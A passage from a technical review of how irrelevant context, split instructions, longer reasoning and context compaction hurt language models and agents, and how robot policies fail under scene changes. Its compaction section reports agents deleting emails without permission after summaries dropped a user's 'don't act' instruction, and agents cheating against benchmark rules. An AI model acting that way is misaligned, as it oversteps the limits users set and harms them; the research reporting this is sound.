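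A biology task gave similar results. The models received an evolutionary tree and a set of genetic sequences, and had to find every organism that had independently developed the same short pattern. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such organisms to 1% with 25. Across the three models, the number of organisms accounted for 24% to 44% of the explainable variation in performance. No other factor, including prompt length, accounted for more than 17%.

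The scoring rule alone could produce a drop of this size. An answer counted only if the whole set was right. If a model identified each organism correctly with a probability of 0.77, and its errors were independent, its chance of getting the whole set right would be

$$0.77^4\approx 35\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.77^{25}\approx 0.1\%$$

The biology result is weak evidence that models struggle to consider many items together, because ordinary errors would also accumulate with more items. The grid tasks partly avoid this problem because each has a single missing number, but there are still more chances to make a mistake in a long sum.

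Deleting text can't fix this kind of failure, because the model needs every number in the row. Allowing more reasoning, by raising the limit from 4,096 tokens to as many as 16,384, tended to improve accuracy by only 2% to 3% on two of the grid tasks.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often leave details out of a request and supply them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split ordinary instructions into pieces to measure how this affects language models. One original problem states how fast Jay makes snowballs, how fast they melt and how many he wants, and asks how long he will need. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, and later messages add the facts one by one.

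The study used 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. It tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. As a control, the researchers split each instruction into pieces and listed them all in one message. The models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so splitting the instruction had removed little information. When the same pieces were sent over several turns, the average drop was 39%, though elsewhere the paper gives it as 35%, or as 25 percentage points. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

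Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times. They define a model's aptitude, or what it can do on a good run, as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points, so a model that solved a problem in one conversation could easily fail it in the next.

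The failures often began when a model answered too early. It guessed the missing details, produced a full solution and kept relying on that solution after new facts contradicted it. Because the earlier attempt remains in the conversation and closely resembles a correct answer, it can act as a hard distractor written by the model itself.

In tests on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the facts arrived gradually, 76.6% when a final message then repeated them all, and 90.9% when a single message gave all the facts at once. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point gap between the last two scores probably comes from the conversation before it rather than from missing information.

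Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with what the user had said.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the lost performance mainly to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model infers. It notes that the simulated users were passive and did not correct a model's mistaken assumptions, whereas a real user might object at once. The paper reports that rewriting the user's input to close this gap recovered much of the lost performance. GPT-4o's partial recovery after a restatement fits this explanation, but the remaining loss suggests that earlier wrong answers also reduce performance.

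The simulation could also understate the problem. Laban and Hayashi note that their simulated users always supplied enough information eventually and rarely went off topic. A real user might never mention a requirement that seems obvious, such as a rule about which dishes go in the dishwasher.

### When longer reasoning makes errors worse

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that a sentence is irrelevant, but also more chances to use it. Gema and colleagues tested this with questions whose answer was always 2. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, then add one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or fragments of code, before asking how many fruits you have.

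They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they asked each model to think harder and gave it a larger budget of tokens. In the second, they let the model decide how much to write, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With numerical distractors, the results for three models were as follows:

| Model | When asked to reason for longer | When its own answers are ranked by length |
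|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| OpenAI o3 | Fairly stable | Slight fall |

The first method gives better evidence about whether longer reasoning causes errors, because the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. When a model chooses how long to reason, a confusing question might lead to both a long answer and a wrong one. The results therefore suggest that extra reasoning made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, but they don't establish the same for DeepSeek-R1. o3 may have been more stable partly because it wrote less. With code as the distractor, o3 became more accurate when asked to reason for longer, although its overall accuracy was lower.

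The models' written reasoning suggests how the errors arise. Models often began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer and then returned to the details. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible for most problems because exam questions rarely include unnecessary numbers.

A simple model shows why the same habit could help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Suppose that each time the system reconsiders, it abandons a correct answer with probability $s$ and corrects a wrong one with probability $r$. If the share of correct answers starts at $A_0$, then after $n$ rounds it is

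$$A_n=\frac{r}{r+s}+\left(A_0-\frac{r}{r+s}\right)(1-r-s)^n$$

If each round of reasoning spoils a right answer with probability $s=0.02$ and fixes a wrong one with probability $r=0.18$, accuracy approaches 90% however accurate the first answer is. Ten rounds raise accuracy from 40% to 85% on a hard problem, but lower it from 100% to 91% on a trivial one. A convincing distractor increases $s$, which lowers the 90% limit. Real reasoning is not a series of independent rounds with fixed probabilities, but the example shows that longer reasoning can do harm even if every round is much more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

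Models also differ in what misleads them. Gema and colleagues made some of the trivial questions look like famous paradoxes. When asked to reason for longer, o3 did better on these if they contained more distractors, perhaps because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the question actually asked. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led them to replace a reasonable first guess with one based on plausible but misleading features. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

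Lee and colleagues repeated the ranking by length on four of the NoisyBench datasets. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on the other two. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four. Distractors that resembled the question also led models to write more, so this comparison can't show how much of the loss in accuracy came from the reasoning itself. Still, a long answer is a warning sign when the input contains hard distractors.

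## Making language models ignore what does not matter

The most direct remedy for irrelevant text is to keep it out of the input. The household assistant doesn't need recipes to find out where the mugs go, so a search over the owner's notes could leave the recipes out. Many systems that look up documents also discard results that seem unhelpful. But this filtering shortens the input as well as removing irrelevant text, so a higher score afterwards could come from either change.

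### Filtering and shortening the context

Gao and colleagues separated the two effects using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started with 131,000 tokens and removed about 20,000 at a time until 27,000 remained. In one series, the distractors were initially 80% hard passages and 20% random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only hard ones. In the other, they started with the proportions reversed and removed only random passages.

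Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors did better only in the last step, when their share fell from 44% to 3%. In another test, the researchers shortened the context while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy rose in much the same way for all three mixtures.

The attention formula predicts that most of the benefit of removing hard distractors comes from removing the last few. The table applies the formula to both series, assuming that the needed passage has 125 tokens, hard distractors score 2.5 below it, and random passages score 6.5 below it. The 6.5 is only illustrative, because Gao and colleagues measured the scores of repeated filler sentences, not random passages.

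| Tokens left | Hard share when removing hard distractors | Predicted weight on needed passage | Hard share when removing random passages | Predicted weight on needed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 1.4% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 2.3% | 29% | 5.3% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 6.7% | 56% | 5.4% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 54% | 97% | 5.5% |

At 47,000 tokens, four-fifths of the hard distractors are gone from the first series, but those that remain still have about 14 times the weight of the needed passage. For the second series, the formula predicts almost no change when random passages are removed, yet accuracy rose. This is probably because length itself lowers accuracy, which Du and colleagues found even when the extra text was blank.

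Gao and colleagues knew which passages were hard distractors, whereas a real filter has to identify them and can make mistakes. Under the same assumptions, a filter that removes 90% of the hard distractors from the first mixture raises the weight on the needed passage from 1.4% to 12%, and one that removes 99% raises it to about 50%. A filter that strict may also discard the needed passage. Gao and colleagues recommend that developers put more effort into keeping misleading passages out than into retrieving every useful one. That advice is riskier for questions that need facts from several passages. The experiments also cover only question answering.

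### Instructions and rewritten prompts

Developers who can't control a model's input can tell the model how to handle it. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt format designed to help models find and use information in a large collection of text. They tested three open models on NoisyBench with random documents, random chat history and hard distractors. The average score rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, and only one gain exceeded one point. That gain was with hard distractors, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score rose from 6.3 to 14.4, but the same prompt lowered the model's score from 23.0 to 16.7 with random chat history.

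In an earlier method, System 2 Attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, a language model rewrites the prompt without the irrelevant parts and then answers the rewritten version. But the model still has to read the irrelevant parts when it rewrites the prompt, and it may keep a convincing distractor or remove something the answer depends on.

Lee and colleagues tested three newer methods that repeatedly revise the prompt or build up a set of notes for the model to use. The methods did not noticeably improve robustness, even with Gemini 3 doing the revising. They often removed only part of the distracting text and sometimes lost information that the task needed.

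### Rewarding a model for finding the right source

Training can instead teach a model to pick out the useful text. Lee and colleagues built a training set, NoisyInstruct, in which a question may come with a distractor, a hint or both. The hint helps with the question but doesn't contain the answer. They compared three ways of using these examples:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer along with the helpful information.
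- In reinforcement learning with a reward for the answer alone, the model produces several attempts and a second model judges whether each final answer is right.
- The rationale-aware reward adds another check. The model must copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and the judge rewards it if this matches the reference.

The extra check matters because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by luck, even after reasoning from a distractor. A reward for the answer alone would reinforce that reasoning. The share of reasoning that relied on distractors fell during training with the rationale-aware reward.

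The table gives harmonic means over the 11 NoisyBench datasets for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for the answer and the source | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper prints 55.5 for that row, but the harmonic mean of its 11 scores is 44.6. With random documents, most of the combined reward's lead over the answer-only reward comes from one set of logic problems, where the score was 33.4 instead of 15.9. With hard distractors, rewarding the answer alone produced 6.9 of the 8.8 points gained, so most of the improvement did not depend on the combined reward. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained less from the combined reward, between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

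The small Qwen model's starting scores also seem inconsistent. The paper's appendix says the model used for training was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which scores 46.5 with random chat history and 32.7 with hard distractors in the main benchmark results, before any training. Compared with those scores, the trained model would be worse with chat history and barely better with hard distractors. The improvement is clearer for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose untrained scores agree between the training results and the main benchmark. Its score with hard distractors rose from 6.3 to 25.6, although the harmonic mean is very sensitive to small changes when the starting score is that low.

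Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of supervised fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The results may also have been poor because the team cut the fine-tuning examples off at 8,192 tokens, while many test inputs were longer.

The training and test distractors came from different collections, and the researchers checked for overlap. But both sets contained the same three kinds of clutter, and the researchers generated the hard distractors in both with the same procedure. The gains therefore extend to new examples of familiar clutter. These results don't show whether the trained models would also handle other kinds of clutter better, such as interleaved problems.

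### Steering the model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, without altering the prompt or retraining the model. Gupta and colleagues used it to counter several of the presentation problems in CogLoadBench.

They first trained a small network to tell a cluttered prompt from a cleaner version of the same problem, using 30 features of the activations. For steering, they fitted a related score to the drop in answer quality that each kind of clutter caused. They then found the direction $\hat w$ in which the activations predicted a larger drop. As the model reads the context, the method shrinks the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along this direction:

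$$h'=h+\alpha\,\langle h,\hat w\rangle\,\hat w,\qquad \alpha<0$$

With $\alpha=-0.5$ this part is halved, and with $\alpha=-1$ it disappears. The method then restores the vector's original length.

Gupta and colleagues tested steering on legal contracts and scientific papers, using two Qwen3 models and three kinds of clutter. Across these 12 settings, steering raised the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, by 0.42 points. Steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.03. Extra documents alone had lowered the score by 22 to 27 points, averaged over four models, so steering recovered very little of the loss.

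Only the largest gain, 1.76 points with a standard error of 0.71, was more than twice its standard error. If steering had no effect, 12 independent settings would still produce at least one such gain about a quarter of the time. The average gain of 0.42 points is encouraging but weak evidence that steering helps.

The researchers fitted the steering direction on the same datasets and kinds of clutter that they used for testing, though with different examples. But they tested the original clutter score on a kind of clutter left out of its training, measuring how often it ranked a cluttered prompt above a clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The score reached 99% for a larger number of distractors and 75% for shuffled lines, but between 46% and 58% for similar distractors, a second task and missing details. Using four pairs of examples of the new kind raised the average over all five kinds from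 65% to 85%. A developer who knows what clutter to expect could therefore adapt the score with only a few examples.

### What agents lose when they shorten their history

An agent produces much of its own clutter. Every file it opens and every command it runs adds text, until the history no longer fits in the context window, the maximum input that the model accepts. The agent then has to replace the history with something shorter, which is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives the discarded information.

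*MarkovSim* (2026) lists four common approaches. Truncation keeps only part of the history, usually the most recent part. Summarisation replaces the history with the model's own account of it. Decomposition divides the task among sub-agents or stages with separate contexts. External memory stores notes outside the context for later retrieval.

Summaries have the same weakness as rewritten prompts. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the full history and writes short, inconsistent summaries. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites work in which generic summaries lost details that a later step needed.

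Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, compared five methods inside one coding agent. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, two OpenAI models had the following scores out of 1:

| Treatment of the old context | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Own summary, with the full history saved to a file | Similar | 0.24 |
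| Reasoning removed before the summary | 0.43 | Similar |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

None of these changes clearly affected Claude Opus 4.6. The fifth method, which also deletes old tool outputs, performed about as well as the ordinary summary for every model. Anthropic had reported a 29% improvement from a similar method on its internal search test. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) studies a simpler version that hides old outputs but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. According to Salle and colleagues, this version solved as many programming tasks as summaries did, at a lower cost.

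Salle and colleagues also varied how early the agent shortened its history. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well whether this happened at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. The samples were small, with two runs on each of three papers. Losing old text also matters less on these benchmarks, because the agent's work stays on disk and it can reread its files.

A file of code doesn't record what the agent must not do. In ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or submitting work derived from the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the instructions for writing summaries asked for constraints. If each summary dropped each remaining rule with the same 31% probability, about 2.9 rules would be missing by the tenth. The loss was probably slower because models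 differ. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

In a sample of 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

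Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of users' constraints overall, whereas Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of the constraints they inserted into long histories survived. The gap could exist because Wang's team used mostly smaller open models and often joined many separate conversations on similar topics into one long history, while over a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build, which summaries tend to keep. But Wang's team also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method, including summarization, kept more than 28.6% of them.

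Sub-agents could avoid some of this by starting with a fresh context, but *MarkovSim* warns that passing results between them can introduce new errors. Salle and colleagues leave comparing sub-agents to summaries for future work.

External notes worked best when they were short and the model always received them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing instruction to a separate list, which the system attached to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the model's answers agreed with the constraints 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. Saving the full history to a file did not help in Salle and colleagues' tests. An agent whose summary lacks a rule may have no reason to search the file for it.

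The small model needed no special training, and the list worked in ordinary chats, tool use and long research sessions. But these results come from 15 handwritten constraints, which may be easier to recognise than a user's passing remark. An agent may also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

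## Why robot policies fail when the scene changes

A robot that misjudges where a mug is may knock it over, and its next camera image then shows a scene that wasn't in any of its demonstrations. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's joint positions into a movement command, such as a target position for the gripper or a target angle for each joint. Some policies produce a short sequence of commands at a time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, treat each step as an action followed by its result. Together, the two have the probability

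$$\Pr(a_t,\,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,o_t,l)=\pi(a_t\mid o_t,l)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability that the policy $\pi$ chooses action $a_t$, given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $l$. The second is the probability that this action changes the room's state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, which affects what the robot sees next.

### How one error leads to another

In imitation learning, a policy trains on situations that the expert reached. Suppose it makes a wrong move in such situations with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, and every step spent off course costs 1. If it always recovers at once, a task of $T$ steps costs $\varepsilon T$ on average. But a wrong move may lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the policy keeps making mistakes until the end. A first error at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, so

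$$\text{extra cost}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le\varepsilon T^2$$

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this quadratic form in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In a 200-step task with a 0.1% chance of error at each step, a robot that always recovers spends an average of 0.2 steps off course, and one that never recovers spends 18.8. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises these averages to 0.4 and 70.5.

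Robot benchmarks usually score each attempt only as a success or a failure. If a policy makes an error on 0.1% of steps and any error ruins the attempt, its success rate over 200 steps is $0.999^{200}\approx82\%$. In an unfamiliar kitchen where the error rate rises to 1%, the success rate falls to $0.99^{200}\approx13\%$, even though the policy still chooses correctly at 99% of steps.

Error can grow less than quadratically with task length, because longer demonstrations also contain more training examples. If the same rule works at every step, $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps can bring the error rate down to roughly $1/(nT)$, which reduces the quadratic bound to $T/n$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed further that with maximum-likelihood training, the number of demonstrations needn't grow with task length, provided the total reward stays bounded and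 the policy doesn't become harder to learn. This guarantee applies to a robot that works in the same surroundings as the expert, so it doesn't cover a new kitchen.

A robot arm never reproduces an expert's movement exactly, so the size of its deviations matters as well as the number of wrong moves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of time steps $T$, even when the physical system naturally dampens disturbances.

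A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the system shrinks a deviation $e_t$ to $0.9e_t$ at each step. Demonstrations without deviations don't show the policy how to respond to one, and its learned response might add $0.15e_t$:

$$e_{t+1}=0.9\,e_t+0.15\,e_t=1.05\,e_t$$

A deviation of 0.1 mm then grows to 13 mm in 100 steps. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic policies that respond only to the current state. A policy can avoid the problem if it commits to several actions at once, or if it is trained on demonstrations that vary enough around the expert's path.

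*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive individual attempts can be to a change in the scene. The researchers ran a policy called GR00T N1.5 on simulated household tasks in pairs of attempts. Both attempts in a pair had the same starting state and random seed, but the second changed one thing. Dimming the lights to 40% lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, but it changed the outcome in 18 of 80 pairs. Ten successes became failures and eight failures became successes.

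### Which changes hurt most

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *APT* (2026) calls it an in-distribution test because training and testing use the same tasks, objects and instruction templates. According to Zhou and colleagues, the objects' starting positions differ so little between training and testing that the change is hard to see.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes these tasks in seven ways to create a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. *DIVA* (2026) lists between 1,076 and 1,601 tasks for each kind of change. The table gives success rates from the initial analysis in *LIBERO-Plus*. The last column is the average drop across ten policies, four of which are versions of OpenVLA.

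| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | Average drop, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 30 points |
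| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 23 points |

The camera test moved only the external camera, which helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With every view blacked out, success rates fell almost to zero.

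*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers an explanation for the two largest drops. Many policies express movements in coordinates fixed to the room. Moving the gripper towards the mug can then require quite different numbers when the arm starts elsewhere, and a new viewpoint disrupts the learned link between image and movement.

The strength of each change also affects the ranking. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away and, in other tests, around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, changes they call modest. Wang and colleagues tested each change at three strengths. They turned the camera by at most 2, 6 or 10 degrees and kept the wrist view the same. Without any change, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 73.8% of the time.

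| Change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 72.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Camera angle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Robot's starting position | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Blurred images | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |

With strong blur, all 59 attempts that had previously succeeded failed before completing the first stage of the task. These results cover one policy on four tasks, chosen because the policy could already do them. Two other policies had succeeded in only one and two of 40 unmodified attempts, too few for a useful test.

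Training data can change the ranking too. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) tested three policies on ten tasks with 15 kinds of change, scoring how far each attempt progressed. Replacing the object with an unfamiliar one had the largest effect, followed by moving the object and adding distractors. A new camera position came eighth, and lighting and blur came last. All three policies had trained on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations with unusually varied viewpoints and visual conditions.

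Extra objects mattered less in LIBERO-Plus. Five of the ten policies performed almost as well when Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but performance fell much further when they moved the object the robot had to pick up. Neither benchmark systematically varied how closely the added objects resembled the target, so we can't tell from them whether hard distractors cause most of the drop in performance, as they do in language models.

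More recent policies do better on LIBERO-Plus than the ten policies originally tested, which scored between 15.6% and 69.6% overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a policy that had no extra training on modified scenes, compared with 96.8% on ordinary LIBERO. That policy scored 94.9% with changed lighting but only 65.7% with a changed camera and 60.8% with a changed starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for its own policy and 96.2% with a changed starting pose, so sensitivity to starting pose is not inherent in learned policies. That policy still scored only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

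### Whether robots follow the instruction

A policy can appear robust to new wording because it ignores the wording. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on a set of object-moving tasks and dropped clearly only on the set of long tasks. They then replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene and changed the goal to match. Success on tasks altered this way fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object.

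Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a task with a bottle of salad dressing. When they put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. When they left the space empty, the robot closed its gripper on air. Its movement barely changed when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

They conclude that the policies replay memorised movements. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had all scored over 90% on ordinary LIBERO, but they almost always failed when objects moved or the task changed. On one set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did. The policies do use their cameras, since they fail when every view is black, but they may use them mainly to recognise a familiar scene. If a scene always came with the same task in training, a policy could choose its movements from the scene alone and ignore the instruction. This would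 be the same kind of shortcut as identifying mugs by the grey table.

Part of the failure on changed tasks may come from the test itself. *RageVLA* (2026) cites an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5 succeeded on 4% of LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks when its instruction came from the name of the task file, and on 26% when it received the rewritten instruction stored inside the file. So π0.5 can sometimes respond to a new instruction.

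*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy not pretrained on other data. The benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 kinds of change, and each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task. Changing the instruction, even to random words, barely affected ACT, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores its instructions. The table shows how much of its original success rate π0.5 lost on the two-arm tasks.

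| Instruction given to π0.5 | Relative loss of success |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| Instruction for a different task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

A robot that follows instructions should fail at the original task when told to do a different one, so the 87.8% loss is partly a sign that π0.5 uses the text. The loss from rewording is more clearly a failure, because it was nearly as large as the loss from removing the instruction. These percentage losses are measured from a low base, since without any change π0.5 averaged 12.6% on the two-arm tasks and ACT averaged 44.5%.

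Policies also struggle to combine instructions that they can follow separately. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when asked to do both. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 policies on unfamiliar tasks that combined several skills. The average success rate was 2.8%, and nine policies never succeeded. Across all six abilities tested, the average was 32.9% on new tasks similar to those in LIBERO and 7.2% on less familiar ones. One policy with a reported 99.1% on LIBERO scored 8.0% overall. π0.5 did best, with 57.0%.

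### When several things change at once

A stranger's kitchen changes the light, the camera view and the layout together. To judge whether the combination is worse than the separate changes suggest, researchers need a prediction to compare it with. If two changes add separately to the error rate per step, the shares of success that remain after each change multiply, because

$$e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)T}=e^{-\varepsilon_1T}\,e^{-\varepsilon_2T}$$

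Suppose a robot succeeds 97% of the time normally, 60% with a new camera and 75% with a new layout. If each change reduces success by the same proportion in combination as it does alone, the robot should succeed $97\%\times\frac{60}{97}\times\frac{75}{97}\approx46\%$ of the time with both. If each change instead subtracts the same number of percentage points, the robot should succeed $97-37-22=38\%$ of the time. A measured result of 42% would be worse than the first prediction but better than the second.

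Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, running 2,000 trials for each condition. They used six kinds of change and left out the wording of instructions, because the policy seemed to ignore it. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure is a covariance calculated among successful attempts, and it simplifies to

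$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

$\Delta$ is negative exactly when success with both changes falls below the multiplied prediction. Fei and colleagues report consistently negative values, so combined changes hurt this policy more than independent effects would. A negative value alone doesn't show that the joint drop exceeded the sum of the separate drops. For instance, a result of 42% in the example above would give $\Delta\approx-0.006$.

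An earlier paper, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), compared several kinds of change in simulation and on a real robot. New camera positions were the hardest to handle and new backgrounds the easiest, much as in LIBERO-Plus. But it found, unlike LIBERO-Plus, that most pairs of changes did not compound. For example, new table textures and distractors together were no harder than new textures alone. This can happen when both changes cause failures in the same difficult attempts. The two studies used different policies and changes, so neither settles how combinations affect robots in general.

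Larger combinations of changes can severely reduce a policy's success. Xiao and colleagues tested all 12 policies on three of these combinations and measured how much of its original success each policy kept.

| Combination | Average of 12 policies | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 changes, both to starting pose or movement | 16.5% | 43.0% | 52.4% |
| 4 changes, from two categories | 8.5% | 17.7% | 3.5% |
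| 8 changes, from three categories | 2.9% | 4.9% | 0.9% |

X-VLA kept the most performance in the first test and almost none in the other two, so robustness to one combination of changes is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Xiao and colleagues chose combinations that severely reduced the performance of two reference policies without reducing both to zero. The averages therefore describe nearly the worst cases tested, and a typical kitchen may be less difficult. The study also did not compare each combination's effect with a prediction from its separate parts, so it is unclear whether the changes made each other worse.

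### What simulation leaves out

These benchmarks use simulation because tests on real robots take so long. Sedlacek and colleagues ran about 4,000 attempts for each policy. At about 20 seconds per attempt, a real robot would have to move for about 22 hours to test one policy, and somebody would have to put the objects back after every attempt.

Simulators also simplify contact between objects. Morgan and colleagues note that theirs handles only rigid bodies and doesn't fully model uncertain friction, parts that give under pressure, or surfaces that stick and then slip. A test in this simulator can't show how a robot would handle a dishcloth, and it may poorly predict how the robot would grip a wet mug. A simulator can also vary only what its designers thought to include.

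Two of the research groups checked their simulations against real robots. Sedlacek and colleagues first adjusted the simulated arm's joints until it followed a real arm's recorded movements. They then compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, using three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change. Progress in simulation correlated strongly with progress in reality, overall and for each kind of change. The check covered changes to what the robot saw or how it had to move, but not the changes to instructions.

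Morgan and colleagues found a weaker match between simulation and reality. They trained ACT on five real tasks and tested six kinds of change, with 20 attempts for each task and condition. Simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in real ones ($R^2=0.49$). The simulation was better at predicting relative losses. When they divided each success rate by the rate without changes, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. A developer could use such a simulator to identify which changes are likely to cause trouble, but not to guarantee a particular success rate.

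Real robots can also benefit from processing less visual detail. In *See What Matters*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to use a small number of selected points from each camera image instead of a dense grid. They report that success on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions rose by 28.6% compared with the ordinary policy. Irrelevant visual detail may therefore have caused some of the ordinary policy's failures, although the new method also changed how the policy represented positions.

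Larger evaluations on real robots have begun. Sedlacek and colleagues describe RoboArena, a network of testing stations where people compare two policies without knowing which is which. It tests policies in more varied conditions than a single laboratory can. However, the set-ups change often and RoboArena doesn't vary one factor at a time, so its results can show which policy works better but not what made the other one fail.

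## Widening what robots learn from

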